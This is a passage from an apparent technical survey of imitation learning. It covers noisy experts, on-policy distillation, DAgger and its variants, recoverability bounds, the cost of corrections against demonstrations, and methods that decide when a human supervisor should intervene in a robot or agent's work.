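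On HalfCheetah, noise injection did about as well as DAgger, which requires new labels from the expert as the agent learns. Noise injection needs only one round of data collection, before training, which is a big advantage if the expert is a busy person. But the experts in these experiments were trained networks, so the results don't show how well people can demonstrate a task while noise disturbs their controls. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

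### Experts who make mistakes

If a programmer types a wrong command 5 percent of the time, an agent that copies her perfectly does the same and has zero regret by the usual definition. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, set a harder goal, which is to match the programmer as she would be without the mistakes. In their model, the learner sees only a noisy expert,

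π*_η(a | s) = (1 − η) · π*(a | s) + η · ν(a | s)

where π* is the clean expert, η is the noise level and ν is the distribution of the mistakes. With η = 0.05, one command in twenty comes from ν. Regret is measured against π*.

Sriraman and colleagues proved that when a learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs must grow roughly like (1 − η)^(−H) in the worst case, even if it knows η and ν. This happens, for example, in a task where one wrong command takes the run permanently off the expert's path. The right command for turn 50 then appears only in recordings whose first 49 commands were all correct, which is about 8 percent of them. For turn 200, it is about 1 recording in 27,000.

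Now let the agent act, and ask the same noisy expert at each state what she would do. A wrong answer spoils one label, but it doesn't change where the run goes, because the agent's own action decides that. An agent that has learned the first 49 commands can reach turn 50 every time and get an answer there that is right 95 percent of the time. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight for every candidate policy, lets the agent act according to the weighted mixture, and raises the weights of candidates that predict the expert's noisy answers well. It needs on the order of

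H² · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 − η)²)

rounds, where each round is one run with an answer at every state, and ε is the permitted squared Hellinger distance between the clean expert's trajectories and the agent's. Going from 50 to 200 turns multiplies the number of rounds by 16. With 5 percent noise, it multiplies the worst-case number of demonstrations by about 2,200.

The horizon can drop out altogether under a condition called κ-domination. For every action that the clean expert or a candidate policy π might take, it requires

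ν(a | s) ≤ κ · (π*(a | s) + π(a | s))

In other words, the noise must not produce any of these actions far more often than the policies do. If the expert rarely uses a command that often appears by mistake, her deliberate uses are hard to tell apart from the mistakes. When the expert and all candidates are deterministic, the condition always holds with κ = 1. Sriraman and colleagues proved that horizon-free guarantees are impossible in general without this condition. Their general method for using it tests candidates one at a time, so the oversight it needs grows with |Π| instead of log|Π|. For a million candidates, that factor is a million instead of 14.

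Another method needs far fewer rounds if the expert, when she makes no mistakes, always takes the same action in the same situation. It needs about log|Π| / (ε · (1 − α(1 + ρ))²) rounds and works even when the noise is unknown. Here α is an upper limit on η, and ρ is the highest probability that ν gives to any single action. The method requires α(1 + ρ) to be below 1, which makes the right action more common than any particular wrong one. With α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.01, the noise multiplies the number of rounds by only 1.6, whatever the horizon.

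All of this assumes that mistakes are random, but a programmer who misunderstands the leap-year rule will give the same wrong answer no matter how often the agent asks. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that their noise model is idealized.

### On-policy distillation

Noisy experts may help explain the success of **on-policy distillation**, a way of training one language model (the student) with another (the teacher). The student generates a text, the teacher computes the probability of each token in it, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the student instead learns from texts that the teacher generated.

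Developers usually measure the gap between a teacher model and its student with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The forward direction penalizes the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write, and the reverse direction penalizes it for writing things to which the teacher gives a low probability. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a student of limited capacity may concentrate on some of the teacher's behaviors rather than reproduce all of them.

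On-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning even when student and teacher share an architecture, so a student too weak to copy its teacher can't be the whole explanation. Sriraman and colleagues tested their own explanation with a small model that adds 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out its intermediate results. Their noisy teacher had a 20 percent chance of making a mistake at each token, and after its first mistake it produced only noise. Fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from this teacher, even after more than a million interactions. A version of on-policy distillation based on NAIL reached perfect accuracy. It differs from the standard version mainly because the student always writes its most probable token, which prevents errors from random sampling. With a noise-free teacher, plain fine-tuning learned fastest.

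The second test used grade-school math problems, a teacher with 1 billion parameters and a student with 270 million. To create noise, the researchers raised the teacher's sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, until its accuracy fell from about 60 percent to zero. Only the reverse-KL version of their method still learned anything useful. This is possible because a higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities but doesn't change their order, so the teacher still gives the right token the highest probability even when it rarely writes a correct solution.

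These experiments are small, and students may tolerate noisy teachers for another reason. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) reports that students trained only on texts with noisy teacher signals improved about as fast as students trained on all the texts. The improvement may therefore not come from matching the teacher at all, in which case it is weak evidence for any theory of imitation.

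### Students that cannot copy the expert

A policy class is misspecified when it doesn't contain the expert's policy. In this case, the weakness that Rohatgi and colleagues found in the logarithmic loss persists even with unlimited data. Suppose one candidate policy copies the programmer perfectly in 99 percent of repairs but gives zero probability to a command she uses in the rest. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as that command appears in a recording. Training will then favor a candidate that is mediocre everywhere but gives every command some probability, and more demonstrations only make the missing command more likely to appear.

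Mixing a little of the expert's own probabilities into each candidate before calculating the loss prevents this extreme failure. A teacher model can supply those probabilities, but a person can't. Even with this mixing, the error can grow with H. The ρ-estimator, which compares candidates on whole trajectories with a penalty that can't become infinite, avoids this growth but is computationally impractical. For a simplified kind of language model, Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with H.

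A student may be able to solve a task without copying the expert's usual method, but the demonstrations may rarely show the alternative. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) measures this with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability that the best available student policy gives to a response and the probability that the expert gives to it. Suppose a small model can't follow an expert programmer's usual reasoning but could fix the bug by printing values after every line. If the programmer works that way in 1 repair out of 500, the coefficient is 500. The paper proves that in the worst case the number of demonstrations must grow with this coefficient, even if the expert never fails and one of the policies available to the student is perfect.

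Asking the expert about states the student itself reaches can make the student's job easier. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that the student then only has to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected reward of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, if the expert chooses between two equally good search commands out of habit, a policy has to reproduce that habit, while the value function gives both commands the same value.

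Their algorithm, OVI, trains the policy one step at a time. It runs the agent up to that step, asks the expert what she would do there, and adjusts the policy until no candidate value function rates the expert's choices much higher than the agent's. The true value function is among the candidates, so the agent can't be losing much reward. The number of queries required for the guarantee grows with H⁵/ε⁴, where H is the number of steps and ε is the regret. For 50 steps and a regret of 0.1, that is about 3 trillion. But in simulated control tasks, OVI outperformed both behavior cloning and DAgger after ten rounds of queries, and its lead was largest when the agent's network was much smaller than the expert's. Viano and colleagues also proved that recordings alone can't provide the same benefit in general.

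Interaction with the expert doesn't always help. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs problems in which the expert is optimal and the student's policy class contains an equally good policy. Finding a nearly optimal policy still takes about as many expert queries as there are candidates, up to 2^H, unless the student makes a similar number of simulator queries. Viano and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the student can represent the expert's value function.

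Practice in the environment can also supply what the expert's recordings lack. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) compares the expert to a tightrope walker whose skill the learner can't match. It proves that the learner benefits from practicing in states that good policies within its own abilities would reach, as well as in states from the expert's runs.

### Which failures more demonstrations cure

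Suppose a task grows from 50 to 150 steps and the developer wants the same final error. The same number of demonstrations is enough if the expert is clean, the set of actions is finite, and the policy class contains the expert's policy and doesn't grow with the task. For continuous actions in a stable system, the worst case requires about 131 times as many demonstrations, if the error on the expert's states is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. With 5 percent noise, the factor is about 169. More demonstrations could in principle fix both problems, but few experts could provide that many. For a misspecified student trained with the logarithmic loss, there may be no sufficient number.

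For continuous actions, demonstrations can still be a practical remedy if the expert records some of them under small disturbances. Random mistakes require labels at states the student reached itself. A student too weak to copy the expert may benefit from such labels or from practising on its own, if it can represent some other good way of doing the task. If the student lacks information the expert had, such as a colleague's answer, more recordings of the expert's actions won't help, and the developer has to add the information to the student's input.

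## Corrections at states the agent reached itself

One way to teach an agent to recover from its own mistakes is to let it make them and ask a programmer what she would do next. The standard method is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. Its error bound can grow with H, the number of steps in a run, instead of H². Whether DAgger uses the programmer's time better than demonstrations do depends on how much harm a single mistake does, and on whether we count her work in whole runs or single answers.

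### DAgger step by step

For the agent that repairs the calendar library, DAgger works like this:

1. The programmer demonstrates a few repairs, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The agent attempts some repairs with that policy. For every turn, the programmer writes down the command she would have given in that situation.
3. The developer adds her answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
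4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best on fresh tasks.

If the agent opens the wrong file at turn 12, her answer for turn 13 shows how to get back on track from there.

In its general form, DAgger also lets the expert and the agent share control. In round i, each command comes from the expert with probability β_i and otherwise from the agent, and the expert labels every state either way. The first round usually has β = 1, which produces ordinary demonstrations, and β might then halve every round. Mixing helps because an early policy reaches many states that better policies will never reach, so labels there are of little use. But the expert's share has to shrink, because even with β = 0.01, almost 40 percent of 50-turn runs still contain a command from the expert, and the states that follow it depend partly on that command. The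 guarantee requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering for a kart on a track that floats in space, and each lap gave about 1,000 labeled images. More laps of demonstrations didn't reduce the number of falls, because most laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After five rounds of DAgger the kart almost never fell, and after fifteen it never did. The fifteen rounds took about 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes of driving at five images per second.

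In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A policy trained on its demonstrations often got stuck right in front of an obstacle, a position the demonstrations didn't cover. DAgger learned to free Mario from there. Halving β each round took Mario slightly farther than dropping it to zero after the first round (3,030 units against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long), possibly because early policies spent much of their time stuck in one place, which filled the data with near-identical labels.

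The students in both games were linear models, almost certainly too simple to reproduce their experts. The failure of extra demonstrations therefore doesn't contradict the horizon-free bound for behavior cloning, which assumes that the student can represent the expert.

### Imitation as a game over many rounds

To prove that DAgger works, Ross and colleagues treated training as a prediction game. In round i, the learner chooses a policy π_i and then receives a loss function ℓ_i, where ℓ_i(π) is the share of the states π_i visits at which a policy π would disagree with the expert. The loss function changes from round to round because each new policy visits different states.

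Online learning is the study of such games, including those where an adversary picks each loss function. A "no-regret" algorithm does almost as well, on average, as the best single policy chosen with hindsight:

(1/N) · Σ ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ min_π (1/N) · Σ ℓ_i(π) + γ_N

Here N is the number of rounds, and γ_N shrinks toward zero as N grows. This "regret" counts prediction errors instead of lost reward and compares the learner with the best fixed candidate instead of the expert.

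The left side is the average, over the N policies, of how often each one disagrees with the expert on the states it visits. This is the error rate that matters when the agent acts, and behavior cloning doesn't measure it. At least one of the N policies does no worse than this average. Suppose some fixed policy would match 99 percent of the expert's answers across all rounds, and γ_N is 0.002. Then at least one of the trained policies disagrees with the expert on at most 1.2 percent of the states it visits.

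DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far, so it picks the policy that would have done best up to that point. This strategy, called "follow the leader", has the no-regret property if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped in the policy's parameters), and the number of rounds then has to grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover the models that developers train. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also cautions that the bounds assume a low loss is achievable at the visited states and don't guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

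### Labeling a finished run or taking over

In the original version of DAgger, the agent stays in control and the expert provides labels. This suits a coding agent fairly well, because the programmer can read the log afterwards and take her time over each label. Driving is harder to label this way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* that a person who isn't in control gets no direct feedback on her own steering, which is likely to make her labels worse. The car also keeps following the agent's commands, even when they are dangerous.

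According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), mixing control at random can make it hard for the expert to give useful corrections, because constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's can make the system oscillate.

In a live takeover, the expert watches the agent, takes control when something goes wrong and hands it back once the system is safe. She sees the effect of each action and can prevent damage, but only her first action responds to a state the agent reached by itself. In the earlier example where a stronger model took over after 29 failed turns, every command after its first responded to a state that the stronger model had helped to create. A long takeover is in effect a demonstration that starts from the agent's mistake. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* notes that such methods tend to do well in experiments, even though long stretches of expert control can lead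 far from the states the policy would visit.

### What one mistake can cost

A low error rate on the agent's own states is not yet a guarantee about reward. For that, we need to know how much a wrong action costs if the expert acts from then on. The largest such cost is the **recoverability** μ. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward to expect from state s onward if the agent takes action a and the expert makes every later decision. Then

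μ = max [ Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a) ]

over all states, actions and steps, with negative differences counted as zero. A small μ means that the expert can repair any single mistake cheaply.

The regret bound follows from handing over the task one turn at a time. Imagine 51 versions of the 50-turn repair. In version 0, the programmer gives every command. In version 1, the agent gives the first command and she gives the rest, and so on until version 50, where the agent does everything. Versions 11 and 12 differ only in who decides at turn 12. If the agent chooses the programmer's command there, nothing changes. If it doesn't, the change costs at most μ, because she acts from turn 13 onward in both versions. The expected loss from this one step is therefore at most μ times the probability that the agent disagrees with her at turn 12. Adding up all 50 steps gives

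J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μ · H · ε

where ε is the agent's average rate of disagreement on its own states.

With ε = 0.01, up to one unit of reward per turn and μ = 1, the loss is at most 0.5 of the 50 units. The earlier bound was 12.75 units, under the assumption that the first mistake ends all reward. However, ε was measured on the expert's states for that bound, while here the agent has to use the corrections to learn to match 99 percent of her commands on its own states.

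If the agent opens the wrong file, the programmer can close it and continue the repair, losing only one turn, so μ = 1. If the agent deletes the repository and its only backup, no command can restore them, and every remaining turn earns nothing. Deleting them on turn 1 loses all 50 units, so μ = 50 and the bound becomes 25 units, as bad as the classical bound for behavior cloning. The programmer can still label the state just before the deletion, but the agent learns nothing useful from her labels for later turns.

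μ describes the worst possible mistake, so one destructive command raises it to 50 even if the agent hardly ever uses that command. The turn-by-turn argument also gives a finer estimate based on the average mistake. If one mistake in a hundred adds 50 units of loss and the others add one unit each, the average is 1.49 units per mistake, and the expected loss is about 0.75. Developers can also lower μ without more labels, for example by having the agent work on a copy that the programmer can restore with one command. Deleting everything then does about as much harm as opening the wrong file.

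Such safeguards are not always available. Liu and colleagues argue that recoverability often fails in risk-sensitive settings, where some wrong actions do lasting damage.

A student that can't represent its expert will keep making some mistakes, and recoverability limits how much reward it loses to them. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) restates the guarantee for this case. Regret against the expert is at most μH times the sum of γ_N and the best available policy's disagreement rate, averaged over the rounds. If that policy still disagrees on 2 percent of the states, the bound levels off at 1 unit for μ = 1 and 50 turns. Foster and colleagues' corresponding bound for behavior cloning multiplies the remaining error by R · H, or 2,500 in this example, so a 2 percent error on the expert's states could mean losing all 50 units.

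*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* also provides an efficient algorithm for policy classes that lack the convexity DAgger's proof relies on. The algorithm trains a group of policies on the expert's answers plus random extra examples, but it needs access to a set of states that covers every state any candidate policy might visit. Bootstrap-DAgger, a simpler version without this requirement, beat both DAgger and behavior cloning on several simulated control tasks.

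### Learning from the expert's costs

DAgger's training treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how this can go wrong when a car learns to drive near a cliff. If the car drives straight off the edge, the expert's advice after that is to keep going straight, which is very easy to predict. A learner that only counts disagreements could therefore settle on driving off the cliff.

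Their alternative, AggreVaTe, teaches the agent to predict the penalties that follow its actions. The agent acts until a randomly chosen turn, tries some action there, and hands control to the expert for the rest of the run. The label is the total penalty from that action onward. Over many runs, the agent learns to choose actions after which the expert can still do well. It avoids the cliff because even an expert can't recover from the fall. The regret bound is H times the avoidable penalty per turn, plus terms that shrink with more rounds, so harmless disagreements with the expert don't increase it.

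These labels take a lot of work to produce. In a 50-turn repair, the programmer would carry out 24.5 turns on average to produce a single training example, while the same number of DAgger answers would give 24 or 25 examples. If the agent tries actions at random, the bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible actions. Viano and colleagues observe that the learner needs the expert's value for an action, which is hard to estimate when nobody scores the runs. For the coding agent, the test suite could provide the score, though one pass or fail is weak evidence of how good the tried command was.

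AggreVaTe can also mislead an agent that is much weaker than its expert. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the short road without trouble, so its costs make that road look better. An agent that can't steer precisely enough will take the short road and fall, even though it could have managed the long one.

Foster and colleagues note that the older guarantees showed only that AggreVaTe is no worse than methods like DAgger. They constructed a two-step problem in which AggreVaTe is far better, because the expert's choices are complicated but their values are simple. The advantage disappears if the learner gets the values only for states in the expert's demonstrations.

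### The objection that interaction gains nothing in general

The apparent advantage of corrections in the bound μεH comes from comparing DAgger with an older, looser analysis of behavior cloning. If the reward range is R = H and the policy uses the same rule at every step, the newer analysis gives behavior cloning a regret of order H · log|Π| / n for n demonstrations. DAgger's guarantee for n fully labeled runs is μH · log|Π| / n, which is the same when μ = 1.

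A better interactive algorithm can't change this in general. Foster and colleagues proved that for every horizon H and number of runs n, there is a problem with μ = 1 in which any learner has an expected regret against the expert of at least a constant times

H / n

This holds even if the learner can question the expert at every step and knows exactly how the environment responds to its actions. The problem needs only two states, two actions and two candidate policies.

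An example shows why questions don't help. Suppose that one bug report in a hundred comes from a project with an unusual build tool, and that every turn in this project requires one of two commands. The programmer knows which, and the wrong one wastes that turn but does no further harm, so μ = 1. The probability that the agent has not seen such a project after 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. It then has to guess, and a wrong guess wastes all 50 turns whenever the project comes up. The expected regret is 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 50, or about 0.09 units. It makes no difference whether the agent or the programmer carried out the 100 runs, because neither of them decides which project comes next.

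Interaction does have an advantage if the policy has a separate rule for each step. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for a version of DAgger then improves to about μ · log|Π| / n, while behavior cloning stays at R · log|Π| / n. In the earlier example with 50 separate tables, log|Π| was 11,513. To keep regret within 5 units, behavior cloning would need on the order of 115,000 demonstrations, and DAgger with μ = 1 would need on the order of 2,300 labeled runs, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic terms. This advantage depends on mistakes being repairable. In Rajaraman and colleagues' dead-end problem, μ is about as large as H, so corrections don't help even with separate tables.

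Almost all practical systems share parameters across steps, so Foster and colleagues consider the negative result the more relevant one. They note that interaction can still help a student that can't represent its expert, and that it can give access to informative states the expert never visits. In one of their constructions, querying the expert once at such a state reveals which of two candidate policies the expert is using. DAgger would miss this because nothing in the algorithm steers it toward that state.

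### Counting answers instead of runs

All of these comparisons count trajectories, but Li and Zhang counted labeled states instead. In their method, STAGGER (state-wise DAgger), the expert labels one random state per run.

The proof is easiest to follow when every candidate policy is deterministic. STAGGER starts with all of them, say a million. At each turn, the agent picks one of the remaining candidates at random and takes the action it gives. When the expert labels a state, STAGGER removes every candidate that would have acted differently. If 30 percent of the candidates disagree with the expert, the agent had a 30 percent chance of being wrong at that state, and STAGGER removes that 30 percent. The agent can't have a high chance of error many times, because each time the pool shrinks, and the expert's own policy always stays in it. The sum of these chances over all rounds can't exceed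 the natural log of 1,000,000, which is about 13.8, no matter how many labels the expert gives.

After N labels, the average error rate is therefore at most about 13.8/N. Inserting this into μεH gives the regret against the expert. In general, for B candidate policies and with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

μ · H · (log B + 2 log(1/δ)) / N

This result is compatible with the lower bound. In the example with the unusual build tool, the same command is right at every turn, so the agent learns no more from the 50 labels in a demonstration than from one. Li and Zhang observe the same about the problem behind Foster and colleagues' proof, where STAGGER needs about as many runs as behavior cloning but only one label from each. STAGGER needs fewer labels there only because it spreads them over more runs, so an expert who labeled one turn in each of her own runs would teach the agent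 just as much.

### A break-even calculation

A correction usually takes more effort than one recorded command in a demonstration, and the cost ratio C says how much more. With the effort of N corrections, the expert could record C · N / H demonstrations instead. Behavior cloning then has a regret of order R · H · log B / (C · N), compared with μ · H · log B / N for STAGGER. Ignoring constants, STAGGER has the better guarantee when

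C < R / μ

Suppose the programmer has time to record 100 repairs of 50 turns each, or 5,000 commands. With R = 50 and a million candidate policies, behavior cloning's regret is of order 50 × 13.8 / 100, or 6.9 units. Spending the same time on corrections gives the following values, which also omit constant factors.

| Cost ratio C | Corrections she can give | STAGGER's regret, μ = 1 | STAGGER's regret, μ = 10 |
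|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 6.9 (break-even) |
| 20 | 250 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 50 | 100 | 6.9 (break-even) | no guarantee (above 50) |

If one mistake can forfeit the whole reward, then μ = R and the break-even point is C = 1, so corrections would be worthwhile only if they were cheaper than demonstrations.

The value of C depends on how the programmer works. Suppose each command in a demonstration takes her one minute, and reading one turn of the agent's log takes 20 seconds. To correct a random turn, she first has to read 24.5 earlier turns on average, which takes about eight minutes. Her answer takes another minute, so C is roughly 9. This is well below 50, so STAGGER has the better guarantee if mistakes do little harm, but with μ = 10 she should record demonstrations.

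If she labels all 50 turns of one run, she reads each turn only once, and C falls to about 1.3. But when μ = 1, the guarantee for fully labeled runs is no better than the one for behavior cloning. Li and Zhang acknowledge that a short stretch of consecutive corrections may take less effort than separate questions about each state, and they leave a more refined model of that effort for later work.

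Their count also leaves out the agent's practice. In the top row of the table, the agent completes 5,000 runs and updates its policy after each one, while behavior cloning trains once on 100 recordings. That much practice may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is a serious expense for a large language model or a physical robot.

### A few demonstrations before the corrections

STAGGER starts with an untrained agent, which may fail so early that the expert's labels are of little use. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, starts with demonstrations, discards every candidate policy that contradicts any of them, then runs STAGGER with the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of behavior cloning's and STAGGER's, though the part based on demonstrations can be worse than behavior cloning's by a factor of up to H. Li and Zhang suspect this factor comes from their proof, not the method. The developer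 doesn't need to know R or μ beforehand, as she would to choose between behavior cloning and STAGGER by their bounds.

In some problems, the combination does much better than either source alone. Li and Zhang illustrate this with a car that an expert drives along the edge of a cliff. Any wrong action at the edge sends the car over it for good. Occasionally, the car moves by chance onto a safe slope, and the expert drives it back to the edge. A wrong action on the slope takes the car to a rest area, where it stays until the agent finds the right way out.

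Behavior cloning fails because the expert never visits the rest area, so the demonstrations don't show how to leave it. The agent can avoid getting stuck there only by learning the right action for nearly every position on the slope, where the expert seldom goes. STAGGER fails because its early policies drive off the cliff almost immediately, so most of the expert's labels go to a state where no action matters. With WARM-STAGGER, a few demonstrations teach the agent to stay on the edge. Its mistakes on the slope then take it to the rest area, where one label from the expert shows it how to leave.

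For S states, this takes about S recorded actions across all demonstrations, plus a constant number of corrections. Behavior cloning and STAGGER can each still lose a constant share of the reward, even with H times as many recorded actions or corrections.

Li and Zhang also simulated a version of the problem with 200 states on the edge, 1,000 on the slope and a horizon of 100 steps. Behavior cloning did poorly even when its demonstrations covered 80 percent of the slope, which by a rough calculation takes more than 200 demonstrations. With two demonstrations, WARM-STAGGER still had to explore the edge and often fell. With eight, it needed far fewer labels than either alternative. Eight demonstrations cover nearly all of the edge but only about 6 percent of the slope, so the agent must have relied on the way out of the rest area.

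### Experiments with simulated robots

The cliff problem was built to favor the combination, so Li and Zhang also ran tests on four standard tasks in which a simulated body has to move forward (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D). Trained neural networks served as experts, and each run lasted 1,000 steps.

When a correction cost the same as a recorded action (C = 1), STAGGER reached a given level of performance with fewer labels than behavior cloning, and its results varied less. The advantage was larger on the harder tasks and small on Ant and Hopper. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat behavior cloning with half as many labels, so its break-even C there would be 2 or higher. On Walker2D, it still seemed worthwhile at C = 3. These values are far below what a ratio like R/μ = 50 would suggest, although the experiments didn't measure μ.

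The researchers tested WARM-STAGGER with a fixed total budget of 400 units for Ant and Hopper and 1,200 for the other two tasks, and spent an eighth, a quarter or half of it on demonstrations. At C = 1, WARM-STAGGER performed better than STAGGER on Ant and about as well on the other tasks. At C = 2, it outperformed either method alone on all four tasks when the share of demonstrations was well chosen. A developer would have to find that share by trial, which also takes labels.

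The comparison also favors corrections in one respect. Behavior cloning received the expert's actions in order, one run after another, so a budget of 400 units covered less than half of a single run. STAGGER's 400 labels at C = 1 came from 400 different runs, which required 400,000 steps of practice in the simulator. The researchers chose this arrangement because earlier experiments had found these tasks insensitive to the horizon, but it gives behavior cloning much less variety per label.

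Li and Zhang state further limits. Their theory covers a finite set of actions and a consistent expert whose policy is among the candidates, while the simulated robots use continuous actions. They propose testing the methods next on Atari games and on training language models with other models' outputs. The methods also aim only to match the expert, so the expert's performance limits what the agent can learn. The values of C were also assumptions. A neural network can answer a question about the agent's state as easily as it can act on its own, but a person may not find the two equally easy.

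## Deciding when the agent should ask for help

In Li and Zhang's method, the programmer labels a turn chosen at random. When the agent already handles most turns well, many of those labels are wasted. The programmer or the agent could choose the turns instead. Who chooses affects how many corrections the programmer gives and which mistakes go unnoticed.

### When the human decides

In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the expert decides when to take over. She does so when she judges that the agent has entered an unsafe region, and the method adds only her actions during these recoveries to the training data.

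Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every policy started from 10,000 labels of ordinary driving and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a short test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the behavior-cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. The researchers caution that there was too little test data for statistical conclusions.

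This rule fails when the expert notices the danger too late to intervene. Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks where a person can't quickly recognize and react to an unsafe situation. A coding agent can delete a directory before the programmer finishes reading the command.

People may also decide when to step in by watching the robot's progress rather than the quality of its actions. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. Measured against a separately trained policy, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but recent progress had stalled or reversed before the takeovers. Someone who waits for a robot to get stuck can miss a harmful action while the task still seems to be moving forward.

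### When the agent decides

ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request help when its situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by training several policies on different random samples of the supervisor's data and checking how much their proposed actions vary. Risk is one minus the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state, as estimated by a trained model.

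The two measures detect different problems. In one of their tasks, a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. The moment just before threading appears in every successful demonstration, so it isn't novel, but a small error at that point can wedge the ring against the cylinder.

The supervisor sets a budget, for example 1 percent of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that that share of the states the robot has visited exceeds it. The robot gets control back when its proposed action is close to the human's and its estimated risk is below the median. In the ring task, all methods began with the same 30 demonstrations.

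| What triggers an intervention | Successes in 100 unaided runs | Interventions per training run | Human actions per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's judgment (HG-DAgger) | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |
| Risk only | 49 | 0.79 | 35.1 |
| Novelty only | 49 | 0.99 | 7.8 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human less often than she intervened when the choice was hers, but each intervention lasted much longer. Its higher success rate may come partly from having more than twice as many corrective actions to learn from. The case for letting the agent decide is stronger when one person supervises several robots. In a study with ten participants who each oversaw three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger led to an average of 9.2 completed tasks, compared with 5.1 when participants had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to intervene.

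ThriftyDAgger can miss a needed intervention for several reasons. Policies trained on the same supervisor's data can choose the same wrong action, so the state doesn't look novel. The risk model can't be relied on for kinds of failure missing from its training data, and Hoque and colleagues trust it only near states it was trained on. The budget also fixes how often the robot asks for help, regardless of how much danger there is. If the robot needs help in 5 percent of states, scattered across many runs, thresholds that flag 1 percent on each measure will miss most of them.

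Measures based on the policy's own uncertainty also need recalibration whenever the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this by using a separate model to estimate from camera images how much of the task is done. The robot calls for help if this estimate drops sharply or stays flat for too long. On each of four simulated tasks, the best settings achieved a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 (the average of the share of failed runs that triggered a call and the share of successful runs that didn't). But progress falls or stalls only after something has gone wrong, so this rule can't prevent mistakes that cause immediate damage.

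Even a justified request is wasted if the human can't help at that moment. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's policy for requesting help on how helpful past interventions had been and how well the robot had managed alone. The policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support, without making experts perform worse.

### Treating an intervention as a reward

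Whatever their rules for when to intervene, all of these methods train the agent to copy what the human does after taking over. This is a problem if the human can see that something is wrong but can't fix it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, when the car should have slowed down much earlier.

*RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the human's decision to intervene as a reward signal. The agent gets a reward of −1 for its last step before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to cause as few interventions as possible. The human's corrections remain in the data as examples of what can happen, but the agent doesn't have to imitate them.

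In a simulated walking task, Luo and colleagues used an expert that scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is a very good policy. With this expert, DAgger and HG-DAgger scored between 12 and 20, while RLIF scored 103. With a strong expert, RLIF scored 109 and standard HG-DAgger scored 54, but HG-DAgger scored 113 when the expert intervened at random times.

However, the weak expert had good judgment about when to intervene. The simulation timed its interventions using a separate estimate of each action's value, which could be far better than the expert's own behavior. RLIF's score with the weak expert fell to 19 when interventions came at random times instead. It also performed worse when the researchers made the value estimate less accurate.

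The theory shows the same dependence. Let gap_expert be the difference in expected reward between the best possible policy and the expert's behavior, and gap_judge the difference between the best policy and the reference policy behind her judgments. Under the paper's assumptions, the regret of RLIF against the best policy is at most

min(gap_judge, gap_expert) + δε / (1 − γ)

where δ is how much worse than her own action the agent's must be before she intervenes, ε is the rate at which the agent disagrees with these two policies, and 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. DAgger's bound has gap_expert in place of the minimum. If the best policy earns 100 units, the expert earns 20 and her judgment reflects a policy that would earn 95, the first term is 5 for RLIF and 80 for DAgger.

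A human operator also supervised RLIF on a real robot arm. In about 20 minutes, the robot learned to insert a peg with a 1.5-millimeter tolerance, reaching a 100 percent success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95 percent success rate.

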